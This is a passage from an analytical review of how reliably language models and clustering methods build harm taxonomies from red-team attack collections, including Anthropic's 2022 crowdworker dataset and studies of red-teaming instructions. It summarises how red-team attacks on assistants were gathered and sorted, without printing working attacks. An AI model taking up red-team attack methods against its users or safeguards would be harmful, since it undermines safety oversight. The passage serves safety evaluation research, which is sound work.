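The researchers ran each model five times on the smallest dataset to measure the effect of chance. Under TnT-LLM, the gap between a model's highest and lowest coverage was 0.03 to 0.16, larger than the 0.02 between the best and worst models in the main experiment. Under CLIMB, the gap between runs was 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 between models. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the main experiment averaged scores over eight datasets, and such averages fluctuate less than scores on one. Still, chance could easily explain the differences between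 models under TnT-LLM, while those under CLIMB are probably real.

The last column of the table shows how consistently other models could apply each taxonomy. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 independently assigned every item to one of the taxonomy's most specific categories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 to 0.65 for the generated taxonomies and 0.585 for the human-made ones. By this measure, the generated taxonomies were about as usable as the human ones, but all the scores are far below Barrie and colleagues' warning level of 0.8. Because the annotators were models, the scores don't measure how well people would agree.

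The taxonomy itself can cause poor agreement. One item was a software build that failed because a server didn't respond in time. All three annotators chose "Timeout Issues" from the human taxonomy and "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors" from TnT-LLM's. CLIMB's taxonomy had both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the annotators split between them.

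The researchers also had models rate the quality of the taxonomies. Ratings for clear wording differed little between taxonomies built by different models, but ratings for non-overlapping categories differed more. The researchers suggest that models differ in when they split or merge concepts. For red-team attacks, every model might write clear headings, but only some might separate "phishing" from "fraud".

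Models also differ in how much their results vary between runs, as the range of theme churn for customer feedback showed. If we compare only one run from each of two models, an apparent disagreement between them may come from one model's instability.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the human taxonomies may have been in the models' training data. If so, the models could have achieved high coverage by reproducing categories from published papers instead of finding them in the bug reports.

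### What agreement between models proves

If several models from different companies produce the same harm category, the category seems unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Similarly, two witnesses who separately describe the same car are more convincing than one. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, formalizes this reasoning. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

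Suppose two models assign attacks to 20 categories, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the 19 wrong categories, both are right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of attacks. They choose the same wrong category for 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 19 = 0.2%. So when they agree, the label is right 99.7% of the time.

The assumption that the two models err independently is weak, because models can share training data and training methods and may have the same blind spots. Shared errors would raise agreement but make it weaker evidence that a label is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Suppose the two labelling models fail on the same fifth of the attacks and choose the same wrong category for 87% of them. They would agree on 0.8 + 0.2 ×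 0.87 = 97% of attacks, but an agreed label would be right only 82% of the time, compared with 80% for one model alone.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

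### How many independent labelling models there are

A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of independent models. For each model, record a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every right one, and let r be the average correlation between two models' records. If each record has variance v, the average of n independent records has variance v/n. When they are correlated, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. This equals the variance for m independent models if:

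m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five labelling models with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent models. Adding more helps little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.67 here.

An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better answer in each of 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models.

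| Study | Labelling models or judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, general preference pairs | 10 (five open models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety pairs | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (calculated from the formula) |

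When all nine models in Kohli's study gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. When all nine were wrong, about half of their errors were reporting a contradiction where people saw none. Labelling models could similarly share a tendency to call ambiguous attacks "fraud". People make correlated errors too, but fewer. On Kohli's three datasets, the effective number of independent voters was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

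The panel's members may make the same mistakes partly because some texts are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or about 14% with finer grouping. This explanation is more plausible for the forecasts, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

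Errors in the reference labels are a more serious problem. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, but 5% of the reference labels are wrong. On the mislabelled items, both models will usually give the right answer and be marked wrong. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.45, although their actual errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed their result, but they tested this on the ten open judges, which were right only about 63% of the time. The effect could be much larger for the leading models.

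Harm categories make this harder to resolve because the reference label may be debatable. If three models label the deepfake video "misinformation" and the human reviewer chose "weaponized LLM abuse", the calculation counts three shared errors, even though the models may only be applying the categories in the same reasonable way.

Mixing different kinds of models can increase the effective number. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open models. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number on the safety pairs from 2.0 to 3.1. However, the small models were less accurate, so they added new errors as well as independent evidence.

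When models assign attacks to existing categories, an analyst can estimate r by having people label a sample of the attacks and comparing the models' errors. This doesn't work when models invent the categories, because there is no correct list to count errors against. If five models each invent a category called "social engineering", they may have found it in the attacks or reproduced it from the same security textbooks. A sixth model with similar training would do little to show which.

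## Harm taxonomies built from the same or similar data

At least four research teams have sorted all or part of Anthropic's 2022 collection of 38,961 red-team attacks by type of harm. Anthropic's researchers used 20 tags, and the other three teams arrived at 38 topics, seven classes and four clusters. Their work is the closest thing to a record of how different analysts categorize the same attacks, but none of the teams set out to test stability, and most of the categories came from people or clustering programs rather than from a labelling model.

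### How Anthropic collected and tagged the attacks

The attacks are conversations that 324 US crowdworkers held with an AI assistant between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked the workers to make the assistant "behave badly". The team suggested a few topics and asked for one topic per attack, but let the workers decide what counted as harmful. After every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the worse one. The team used these choices to train a model that scores each reply for harmlessness. Later researchers used these scores to select attacks.

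About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the collection. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. The collection contains no requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. It also lacks the role-play attacks that Anthropic's staff found when they tried the models themselves, so sorting it by technique would probably produce no role-play category.

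Ganguli and colleagues had people tag a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Three reviewers read each transcript and chose up to two of 20 tags. The researchers had drawn up the list from published taxonomies of language-model harms, industry rules for content moderation, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior (such as lying or cheating) and bullying. "Other" was also common, so the researchers concluded that a fixed list was unlikely to cover everything. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 for raters' agreement on whether an attack had succeeded, measured on a five-point scale, but no agreement figure for the tags.

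To map the whole collection, they took an embedding of each transcript from inside their largest model, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and looked for clusters by eye. They then drew ellipses around the clusters and named them. One cluster contained 916 attacks that sought personal information, such as home addresses.

### Thirty-eight topics and 11,365 leftovers

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether Anthropic's harmlessness scores treat some kinds of harm as less serious than others. They needed a category for every attack but found human tags on only 742, so they ran BERTopic, a program that embeds texts, reduces the embeddings with UMAP, groups them with HDBSCAN and describes each group with keywords. They embedded the full transcripts with the same model that Clio uses. BERTopic sorted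 27,596 attacks into 38 topics and left another 11,365, or 29% of the total, as outliers.

The researchers did not choose the number of topics, 38, but they did set a minimum topic size of 150 attacks, without giving a reason for that value. The smallest topic, about stabbing, has 152 attacks. With a minimum of 250, nine of the 38 topics could not have existed in their published form, including those about stabbing, kidnapping and abortion. Their attacks would have been placed in other topics or among the outliers.

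Full transcripts include the assistant's replies, which seem to have influenced the topics. The keywords for the topic on violence include "violence hotline", which looks more like the assistant's advice than an attacker's request. Another topic, the fourth largest with 2,463 attacks, has keywords such as "assistant sorry" and "assistant sure", and the researchers could not match it to any of Anthropic's tags. The same opening message might therefore be assigned to different topics depending on how the model answered it.

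Harandizadeh and colleagues matched the other 37 topics by hand to Anthropic's tags and map labels. They then matched these, also by hand, to the taxonomy of Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that a model should refuse. That taxonomy has five main risk areas. The matching removed many of the program's distinctions. For example, separate topics about women, Jews, Muslims and religious people in general all became "soliciting discriminatory responses".

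When the researchers compared the result with the human tags, agreement was high for malicious uses, discrimination and information hazards (here, requests for private information). It was poor for misinformation and for harms from the relationship between a person and a chatbot. The researchers suggest that either the crowdworkers' tags or the automatic sorting may be wrong. They dropped both areas, which left 24,017 attacks, or 62% of the collection. They compared average harmlessness scores for only the 5,935 of these attacks that crowdworkers had given the top rating for success.

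The paper lists the settings for each step but no random seed, and it reports only one run. Because UMAP's output can vary between runs, another run might have produced a different number of topics or different outliers.

### Four clusters from about 100 attacks

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, used far fewer attacks, about 100, and kept only the opening message of each conversation. They wanted to see whether language models give less harmful answers after discussing them with other models, and which kinds of attack worked best. They say the attacks came from the 5% of conversations with the highest harmlessness scores. In Anthropic's data a high score means a harmless reply, so either they reversed the scale or they selected attacks that had mostly failed.

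Chern and colleagues grouped the messages with k-means and chose the number of groups, k, by a common rule of thumb. The total squared distance between texts and their group centres, J, tends to fall as k rises, because texts have closer centres. The analyst therefore plots J for several values of k and looks for the point where adding another group barely lowers it. The team tried one to ten groups and settled on four. Where the curve bends gradually, another analyst could reasonably choose three or five. The team did not try 38 groups, which would have averaged fewer than three messages each, since there were only 100 messages.

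The researchers read the messages in each group and named the groups themselves. The four groups cover insults and other emotional abuse, breaches of privacy, crime and intrusion, and physical violence. Llama-2-7b gave its most toxic answers to the privacy attacks, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave its least toxic answers to them. The 100 messages average 25 per group, but the paper doesn't give the size of each group. If the privacy group was small, moving a few messages between groups could have changed this contrast.

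### Seven classes, and a test of four clustering methods

*Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a set of attack questions that Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues at IBM built to test models. They took opening messages from conversations the crowdworkers had rated as successful, and used another scoring model to keep the 500 that had drawn the worst replies. They also removed messages that were too similar. A classifier trained on a small labelled set then sorted the rest into seven classes, including violence, deception and substance abuse, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

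The seven classes existed before the sorting began, so their number is not evidence about the attacks. Violence is the most common class among the human-written attacks, which Kour and colleagues attribute to their deliberate choice of the most harmful ones. They acknowledge that many of the attacks fit several classes and that a better set of labels may exist.

They then added machine-written attacks. For one batch, they gave a language model a topic from their list and asked for questions about it. Because the category was chosen before the attack was written, these attacks are spread fairly evenly over the classes, and sorting them again would partly recover the labels used to generate them.

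The same paper comes closest to comparing methods on one set of harmful prompts. The researchers looked for "vulnerable regions", groups of similar questions that often draw harmful answers from a particular model. They applied four clustering methods to the same embeddings of the combined attacks and compared the clusters with the seven classes. Across five tested models, the adjusted Rand index ranged from 0.04 to 0.33.

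These low scores don't show instability. The clusters are much narrower than the classes, which lowers the index even if every cluster falls inside a single class. The clusters also covered at most about 6% of the attacks, and the researchers do not explain how the index treats the rest. Three of the four methods use the harmfulness of the tested model's answers, so clusters can legitimately differ when the tested model changes. Comparing the four partitions directly with one another would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

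This is also the only one of the four projects in which a language model named the groups. For each cluster, the program gave the model the most central attack and then added attacks as far as possible from those already chosen. Unlike Clio's random samples, this selection doesn't depend on chance, but it lets unusual members strongly influence the name. The names can still mislead, as with the cluster called "How can I steal without getting caught?", which includes a request for pranks to humiliate a colleague into quitting.

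### Why the four results are not a test of stability

| Analysis | Text sorted | Method | What set the number of categories | Where the names came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 1,000 random transcripts | Human tagging | A list of 20 tags | The researchers' list |
| Kour and colleagues | Up to 500 opening messages with the worst replies | Trained classifier and review | A list of seven classes | The researchers' list |
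| Harandizadeh and colleagues | All 38,961 transcripts | BERTopic | A minimum topic size of 150 | Keywords, matched by hand to existing tags |
| Chern and colleagues | About 100 opening messages | k-means | The bend in an error curve | The researchers, after reading each group |

The four analyses differ in the attacks they cover, the part of the conversation they examine, their method and their purpose. Any of these could explain the difference between 38 topics and four clusters, and much of it probably comes from sample size. No one can calculate an adjusted Rand index for the four results as published, because each covers a different set of attacks.

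The comparison does show that an analyst has many defensible choices. Every row describes a procedure that is reasonable for its purpose, but the resulting lists of harms differ. "Adult content" is the third-largest of the 38 topics, with 2,877 attacks, but is not among the four clusters. Deception is one of the seven classes, but none of the 38 topics received Anthropic's "fraud and deception" tag, even though there are topics for theft, hacking and piracy.

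Which harm is most common depends on how the attacks are grouped. Discrimination was the most frequent tag in Anthropic's sample. In the analysis by Harandizadeh and colleagues, malicious uses was the largest category, with 12,397 attacks, ahead of discrimination and hateful content, with 9,907. "Malicious uses" covers theft, drugs, violence and much else, so it would be large in almost any grouping of these attacks.

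Requests for personal information allow a closer comparison, because two of the teams looked for them in the full collection. The category names match, but the BERTopic version has nearly twice as many attacks in its cluster as Anthropic's map, 1,713 compared with 916. The Jaccard index of the two clusters is therefore at most 0.53 (916 ÷ 1,713), which it would reach only if the larger cluster contained every attack in the smaller one.

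A proper test on these attacks would be easy to set up because the collection is public and the BERTopic settings are published. An analyst could run the pipeline 20 times with different UMAP seeds and compare the partitions, then switch from full transcripts to opening messages while keeping everything else the same. This would separate the effect of chance from the effect of the choice of text.

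### A taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts

The harm taxonomy that Rowe and colleagues built from Reddit posts relies much more on a language model. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite extracted 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks", from its summaries of the posts. It then merged them in batches of 200, removing duplicates and differences in wording, and a second round of merging left about 43,000. Two concepts can merge only if they are in the same batch, so the order of the list might affect the result.

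The researchers ranked the merged concepts by how many posts each came from and put only the top 20,000 into a single prompt. They asked the model for a two-level hierarchy that was "granular, comprehensive and actionable", with two to eight subcategories in each category. The model returned 12 categories with 47 subcategories. All the top-level categories, and the assignment of subcategories to them, therefore come from one response by one model.

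Eleven of the model's 12 categories have exactly four subcategories, and the twelfth has three. The prompt allowed two to eight, and it seems unlikely that harms as different as cyberattacks, psychological distress and software crashes all divide naturally into four. The model may have favored lists of four. If so, another model, or the same model with a slightly different prompt, could divide the same concepts quite differently.

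Under these definitions, some subcategories also fit more than one category, so a second run could place them differently and still be correct. The privacy category includes a subcategory for the use of people's data to train AI without their consent, and its definition mentions scraped artwork. The definition of the intellectual-property category also covers the unauthorized scraping of artwork for training. Unexpected charges appear under both financial harm and user frustration.

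Rowe and colleagues stress that their taxonomy distinguishes four kinds of privacy harm, whereas expert taxonomies tend to treat privacy as a single category. If a rerun put training without consent under intellectual property, there might be only three, and this finding would change even though the posts and the worries in them were the same.

The trends over time also depend on the subcategories. One subcategory, with about 8,500 posts, covers grief over the loss of an AI companion, for instance after a company withdraws a model. It shows sharp peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it permanently. These peaks would have been harder to see if a run had placed the posts in a broader subcategory about emotional dependence on AI.

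### What the comparison with an expert taxonomy can detect

Two researchers evaluated the taxonomy by comparing it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy with 24 risk subdomains. They judged 13 subdomains covered, eight partly covered, and three not covered: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. They had agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussing their differences.

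This is useful evidence that the taxonomy includes most of the risks that experts list. Rowe and colleagues go further and conclude that their method "reliably" surfaces well-documented harms, which one run can't establish. The comparison would also miss many changes between runs. The MIT taxonomy has one subdomain for the loss or leaking of private information, and the researchers counted it as covered by three of their privacy subcategories. One broad subcategory or six narrow ones would have covered it just as well, so two quite different taxonomies could both score 13, eight and three.

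The other checks also concern a single run. Two researchers judged whether the model had assigned the right categories to 60 posts. They initially agreed only 72% of the time, and after settling their differences they put the model's precision at 89%. They attribute the disagreement partly to vague posts and partly to the fluid boundaries between harms. With this much disagreement, there is probably more than one good way to draw a category's boundaries.

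### How many of these studies report a rerun

None of the five works compares two runs of its own category generation. Ganguli et al. and Kour et al. fixed their lists in advance, so those lists could not vary between runs. Kour et al. also ran their clustering methods repeatedly, with different tested models and instructions, but compared the results only with the seven classes. Harandizadeh et al. and Chern et al. each report one grouping. No published study appears to regenerate harm categories from one fixed set of red-team attacks while changing only the seed, the prompt or the model.

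Rowe and colleagues came closest to comparing taxonomies built from similar data. The cost table in their appendix lists two rounds of taxonomy generation, one for 12 months of posts and one for all 18, but their results discuss only the 18-month taxonomy. Comparing the two would have been useful but not conclusive, because the longer period added about 248,000 posts and might have contained new harms. Sorting the shared posts under both taxonomies would at least show how many were grouped with different posts.

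The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the output reproducible, but equally good prompts could still produce different output. They recognize this problem and leave it to future work to compare models, prompts and settings on the same posts, which would show how much of the taxonomy is "robust signal versus model artefact".

Cost is not much of an obstacle to repeating this stage. Generating the 18-month taxonomy and assigning every post to it cost $127, out of about $3,500 for the whole project, so ten repeats would have cost less than $1,300.

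## Whether a category that keeps recurring shows a real risk

Suppose a pipeline sorts the same red-team collection 20 times, with new seeds, reworded prompts and different labelling models. A category called "fraud against older people" comes back every time with nearly the same attacks. Someone who reports this as a risk of AI systems has made an inference in four steps:

1. The category recurs.
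2. It recurs because the texts contain a distinct group of attacks.
3. The texts contain this group because attackers outside the exercise do the same thing.
4. What those attackers do causes harm when people use AI systems.

The 20 runs test only the first statement, and any later statement can be false even if the ones before it are true. *ERICA* (2026), a paper on the replicability of clusterings, calls replicability "necessary but not sufficient" for judging whether findings are reliable.

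### Stable groups and the wrong number of groups

Statisticians have studied the link between recurrence and structure most closely for k-means, because analysts often choose the number of groups, k, by looking for the most stable result. In the definition that von Luxburg uses:

instability(k, n) = expected value of d(C(S), C(S′))

S and S′ are two random samples of n texts from the same source. C(S) is the partition of S into k groups, and d is a distance between partitions, such as the matching distance. Because the samples contain different texts, the analyst assigns each sample's texts to the nearest group centres from the other sample before computing d. An analyst with only one red-team collection can use random subsets of it as S and S′. Comparing samples tests more than changing the seed does, because the texts change too.

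In von Luxburg's opening example, the most stable number of categories is the right one. If attacks form four tight groups at the corners of a square, an algorithm with k = 2 can separate top from bottom or left from right equally well. The matching distance between these two solutions is 0.5, the maximum for two categories. If each solution comes up half the time, instability is 0.25. With k = 5, the algorithm has to split one of the four groups, and which one varies from sample to sample. Only k = 4 gives the same groups every time.

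Another of her examples has three groups, two of them close together. Suppose the close pair is bomb-making and drug-making, which both involve chemical recipes, and the third group is romance scams. With k = 2, the best solution is clearly to merge the close pair and keep the scams separate. Every large sample then gives the same two categories, so "dangerous chemistry" recurs in every run even though it combines two different harms.

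Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved the general result behind this example in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. If the quantity that the algorithm minimizes has a single best solution, instability falls to zero as the sample grows. If symmetry in the data makes several solutions equally good, instability stays above zero. Neither condition refers to the correct number of groups. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so in a large enough collection almost any number of groups could look stable, an interpretation von Luxburg calls "distressing".

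A small imbalance in the data is enough to make a clustering stable. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, half the data lie evenly between 0 and 4 on a line and half between 12 and 16. With three clusters (k = 3), splitting the left group is as good as splitting the right one, so the result is unstable. If the right group is slightly larger, splitting it is the single best solution. With shares of 49% and 51%, a rough calculation suggests that two samples of 100 would split the same group only about half the time, but two samples of 40,000 would do so about 99% of the time. The third category is far more repeatable in the larger samples, even though the data still form only two groups.

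The proof assumes an algorithm that always finds the best solution, but ordinary k-means can stop at a worse one. Von Luxburg therefore regards the most pessimistic reading as an artefact of the idealized setting, and she expects ordinary k-means to be unstable in the example with three groups. But in an experiment she describes with three groups of equal size, ordinary k-means with k = 2 nearly always merged the same two groups. The result became unstable when one group held 60% of the data. Results with too few categories can therefore be stable or unstable.

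The usual restarts with k-means++ bring k-means closer to the idealized version. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* that these restarts tend to make the results deterministic. Restarting is a sensible remedy for bad seeds, but it also removes some of the instability that might have revealed a wrong k.

Stability is more useful for detecting too many groups. If the data has two well-separated groups and k is set to 3, ordinary k-means with suitable starting centres splits one group in about half of its runs and the other group in the rest. Von Luxburg limits this conclusion to data with around 10 groups rather than 100, so it offers little guidance on the thousands of small groups that a system like Clio can form.

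### Stable boundaries where there are no gaps

A category can recur even if the texts contain no separate groups. Suppose threatening messages are spread evenly along a line from 0, a mild insult, to 1, a detailed death threat. Ben-David and colleagues show that for any number of categories k, k-means has a single best solution here, which is to cut the line into equal parts. The most severe category begins at 0.67 with k = 3 and at 0.75 with k = 4, so raising k from 3 to 4 moves a message at 0.7 out of that category. For a given k, the boundaries would recur in every large sample, even though their positions depend only on k.

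Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, gives a similar example in two dimensions. If points evenly fill a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, k-means with k = 2 almost always splits it halfway along its length. For a 2 by 1 rectangle, that split is much better because it leaves an average squared distance to the cluster centre of 0.17, compared with 0.35 for a split halfway across its width.

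Suppose the embeddings of attacks vary more by kind of harm than by technique. The pipeline will then group the attacks by harm in every run, even though there are no gaps along either dimension. Another embedding model could spread the attacks more by technique and produce an equally stable taxonomy of techniques. This matters for red-team attacks because Tamkin and colleagues found with Clio that types of conversation blend into one another.

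Mourer and colleagues propose a stricter test. A good partition should be stable, and none of its groups should contain another stable partition:

score = stability of the whole partition − average stability of partitions inside its groups

One test is to add small random changes to the data, cluster again, and measure agreement with the original partition by the adjusted Rand index. The next step is to repeat this inside each group, for several numbers of subgroups, giving larger groups more weight. "Dangerous chemistry" would do badly on this test because it divides just as reliably into bombs and drugs. Groups cut from points spread evenly along a line should also do badly, since each group can itself be cut in a repeatable way.

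This test still requires the analyst to judge how large the random changes should be. Changes that are too large blur groups that lie close together, and changes that are too small make every result look stable. Mourer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one size "implicitly defines what a clustering is", so they test a range of sizes. An analyst could do the same with the embeddings of red-team attacks, but the result would still depend on the embedding model and wouldn't test the names given to the groups.

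A category can also recur because it is broad. According to *What are the true clusters?* (2015), stability is often easier to achieve with fewer clusters than an analyst needs to keep each one homogeneous. A category such as "harmful requests" would recur in any red-team collection, but a developer would learn almost nothing from it. Ben-David and colleagues mention the extreme case, an algorithm that puts everything in one group and is therefore perfectly stable on any data.

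A labelling model could write a similar list of familiar harms for any collection. One check is to remove every fraud attack and run the pipeline again. If "fraud" still appears, the category didn't come from the fraud attacks. Anthropic's 2022 collection allows a similar check without removing anything, because it contains no requests for malicious code. A pipeline that reports a "malware" category there has probably drawn on the model's general knowledge.

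How strongly stability suggests that a category is real also depends on the field. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) explains that in biology, stable clusters are likely to correspond to real and reproducible phenomena such as cell types. Stable clusters of texts may reflect coherent patterns, but people often still have to check whether they mean anything. Cells of one type share biological traits whether or not anyone sorts them, but it is much less clear that "manipulation" and "fraud" differ independently of how people classify them.

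### Repeating a result without recovering the truth

Nobody has a correct list of the categories in real attacks to compare with the runs. A simulation can supply one because the researchers decide what the texts contain. Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2025) tested LDA, the older topic-finding method, this way in *Quantifying consistency and accuracy of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*.

The researchers generated artificial collections of 1,000 documents from a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10 known topics. Each topic was a list of word probabilities, which they set in five ways, ranging from topics that shared no words to topics that were hard to tell apart. They generated 50 collections for each of the five ways and ran LDA on every collection 50 times with different seeds. They repeated these runs with LDA set to find each number of topics from 7 to 13, for 87,500 runs in total.

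For each collection, they calculated the mean similarity m between matched topics and the variance v of that similarity across runs:

instability = √((m − 1)² + v²)

The reported value is the average over the 50 collections. A value of 0 means perfect and constant agreement. Magsarjav and colleagues calculated it once for the agreement of later runs with the first run, and once for the agreement of the runs with the true topics. If runs have a mean similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.6 to the truth, with almost no variance, the two values are about 0.1 and 0.4. (These figures are invented to show the scale.)

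In most comparisons, the runs agreed with one another better than with the true topics. This was true of the full lists of word probabilities under all five ways of building topics, and of each topic's ten most typical words under four of the five. The exception was the set of topics that shared no words, where the typical words LDA found matched the true ones at least as well as they matched those from other runs.

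The cause of the gap probably applies to harm categories too, but the size of the gap doesn't carry over, because LDA is not a language model and the documents were strings of randomly drawn words. By chance, the word counts in each artificial collection differed slightly from what the true probabilities would predict, and every rerun on that collection used the same counts. Reruns on one red-team collection likewise share its peculiarities, including the habits of its most productive contributors.

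Recurrence probably deserves more trust when the categories differ clearly in wording. Requests for nerve-agent recipes and racist jokes use very different words, so a pipeline that keeps separating them has probably found a real difference in the texts. Fraud and manipulation share much of their vocabulary, so a boundary between them could recur without matching any division an informed person would draw.

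Stability also helped identify the number of topics. With four of the five topic-building methods, instability reached a low point or levelled off at around 10 topics, the true number. Coherence, a common score for how well a topic's typical words belong together, generally favored too few topics when topics overlapped. A short list of harms that reads well may therefore have merged harms that an analyst should keep separate.

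### The same software flaws, found again

A test on computer code is closer to red-team analysis, because language models produced the findings and some of the findings are easy to check. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the same security flaws on repeated runs. They gave five configurations of Claude models the same prompt and ten small programs, and ran every combination five times, for 250 runs. They then compared the findings with a reference list of 44 flaws.

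| Findings | Total | In all five runs | In fewer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the reference list | 158 | 134 (85%) | 24 |
| Not on the reference list | 161 | 22 (14%) | 139 |

The total of 158 exceeds 44 because each configuration's findings count separately. Of the 161 findings not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run.

An analyst of harm categories would need to read the table by columns. Of the 156 findings that appeared in all five runs, 86% were on the reference list, compared with 15% of the 163 that appeared less often. Half of all findings were on the list, so recurrence in every run was strong evidence here, raising the chance of a match from 50% to 86%.

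The scoring probably exaggerates the difference. A model got credit for a reference flaw if it reported the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place. But a finding outside the reference list counted as new if its line number changed. If a model repeated such a finding in another run but named a neighbouring line, it could therefore look like two unstable findings.

Recurrence in every run does not establish whether a reported flaw is real. Two examples involve SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input, and neither flaw was on the reference list. In one program, all 25 runs reported a flaw in a function that builds a database command from user input. The report is a false alarm, because the function only prints the command and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another program, all 25 runs reported a flaw in which the command does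 reach a database, and Tal and colleagues think this flaw is probably real.

The recurrence doesn't distinguish the two cases, but reading the code to see where the command goes does. The 25 runs also weren't 25 independent pieces of evidence, since all the models came from one company and could share a tendency to react to text that looks like a flaw.

Omissions can be just as stable. On the largest program, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort scored only 40% in all five runs on a measure that accounts for both missed flaws and extra reports. It missed every reference flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Similarly, a harm may be absent from 20 taxonomies because the labelling model never recognizes it.

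The reference list came from a scanner made by Snyk, the company that ran the study, so the scanner's perfect score means only that it reproduced its own findings. Tal and colleagues say that treating the list as the truth would be circular. The models did best on familiar types of flaw, which a commercial scanner is also likely to cover, so familiarity could explain both why a finding recurs and why it is on the list. Matching a generated harm taxonomy to a well-known expert taxonomy has the same weakness.

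### What the red-teamers had to try

Even a distinct group of texts may be weak evidence about attackers outside a red-teaming exercise, because the organizers may have asked for texts of that kind. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from an open request for any harmful behavior to a single named risk with its own subcategories.

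The researchers then used a simulation to test the effect of instructions. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five models, including the one that wrote them, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

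A pipeline that sorted these attempts would probably find the three kinds of harm in every run, each with about a third of the attacks. These stable categories would reflect a real difference between the texts. But the researchers created that difference, so neither the categories nor their equal sizes would be a discovery about attackers.

Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not which categories emerged, but their figures show how instructions can alter a taxonomy made only from successful attacks. When the instructions named only the broad kind of harm, 19% of autonomy attacks, 15% of physical attacks and 21% of psychological attacks succeeded. With the most detailed instructions, the rates were 15%, 13% and 23%. If each kind of harm had the same number of attempts, the most detailed instructions would raise psychological harm's share of the successes from 38% to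 45%, making it look like a bigger part of the problem.

The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model. These factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

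The attackers were language models, which may follow instructions more literally than people do. A second, stronger attacking model gave the same main results, but that doesn't show how people would respond. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 collection could choose topics more freely, so their categories may better reflect what people think of trying, at least when they are paid to attack a model.

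### Who the red-teamers were

The people who make red-team datasets are a narrow group. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people in eight countries who had created or reused these datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. The researchers first approached the makers and users of the most popular datasets, and only three participants worked in industry, so the sample isn't random. But popular datasets are also the ones other people are likely to sort into harm categories.

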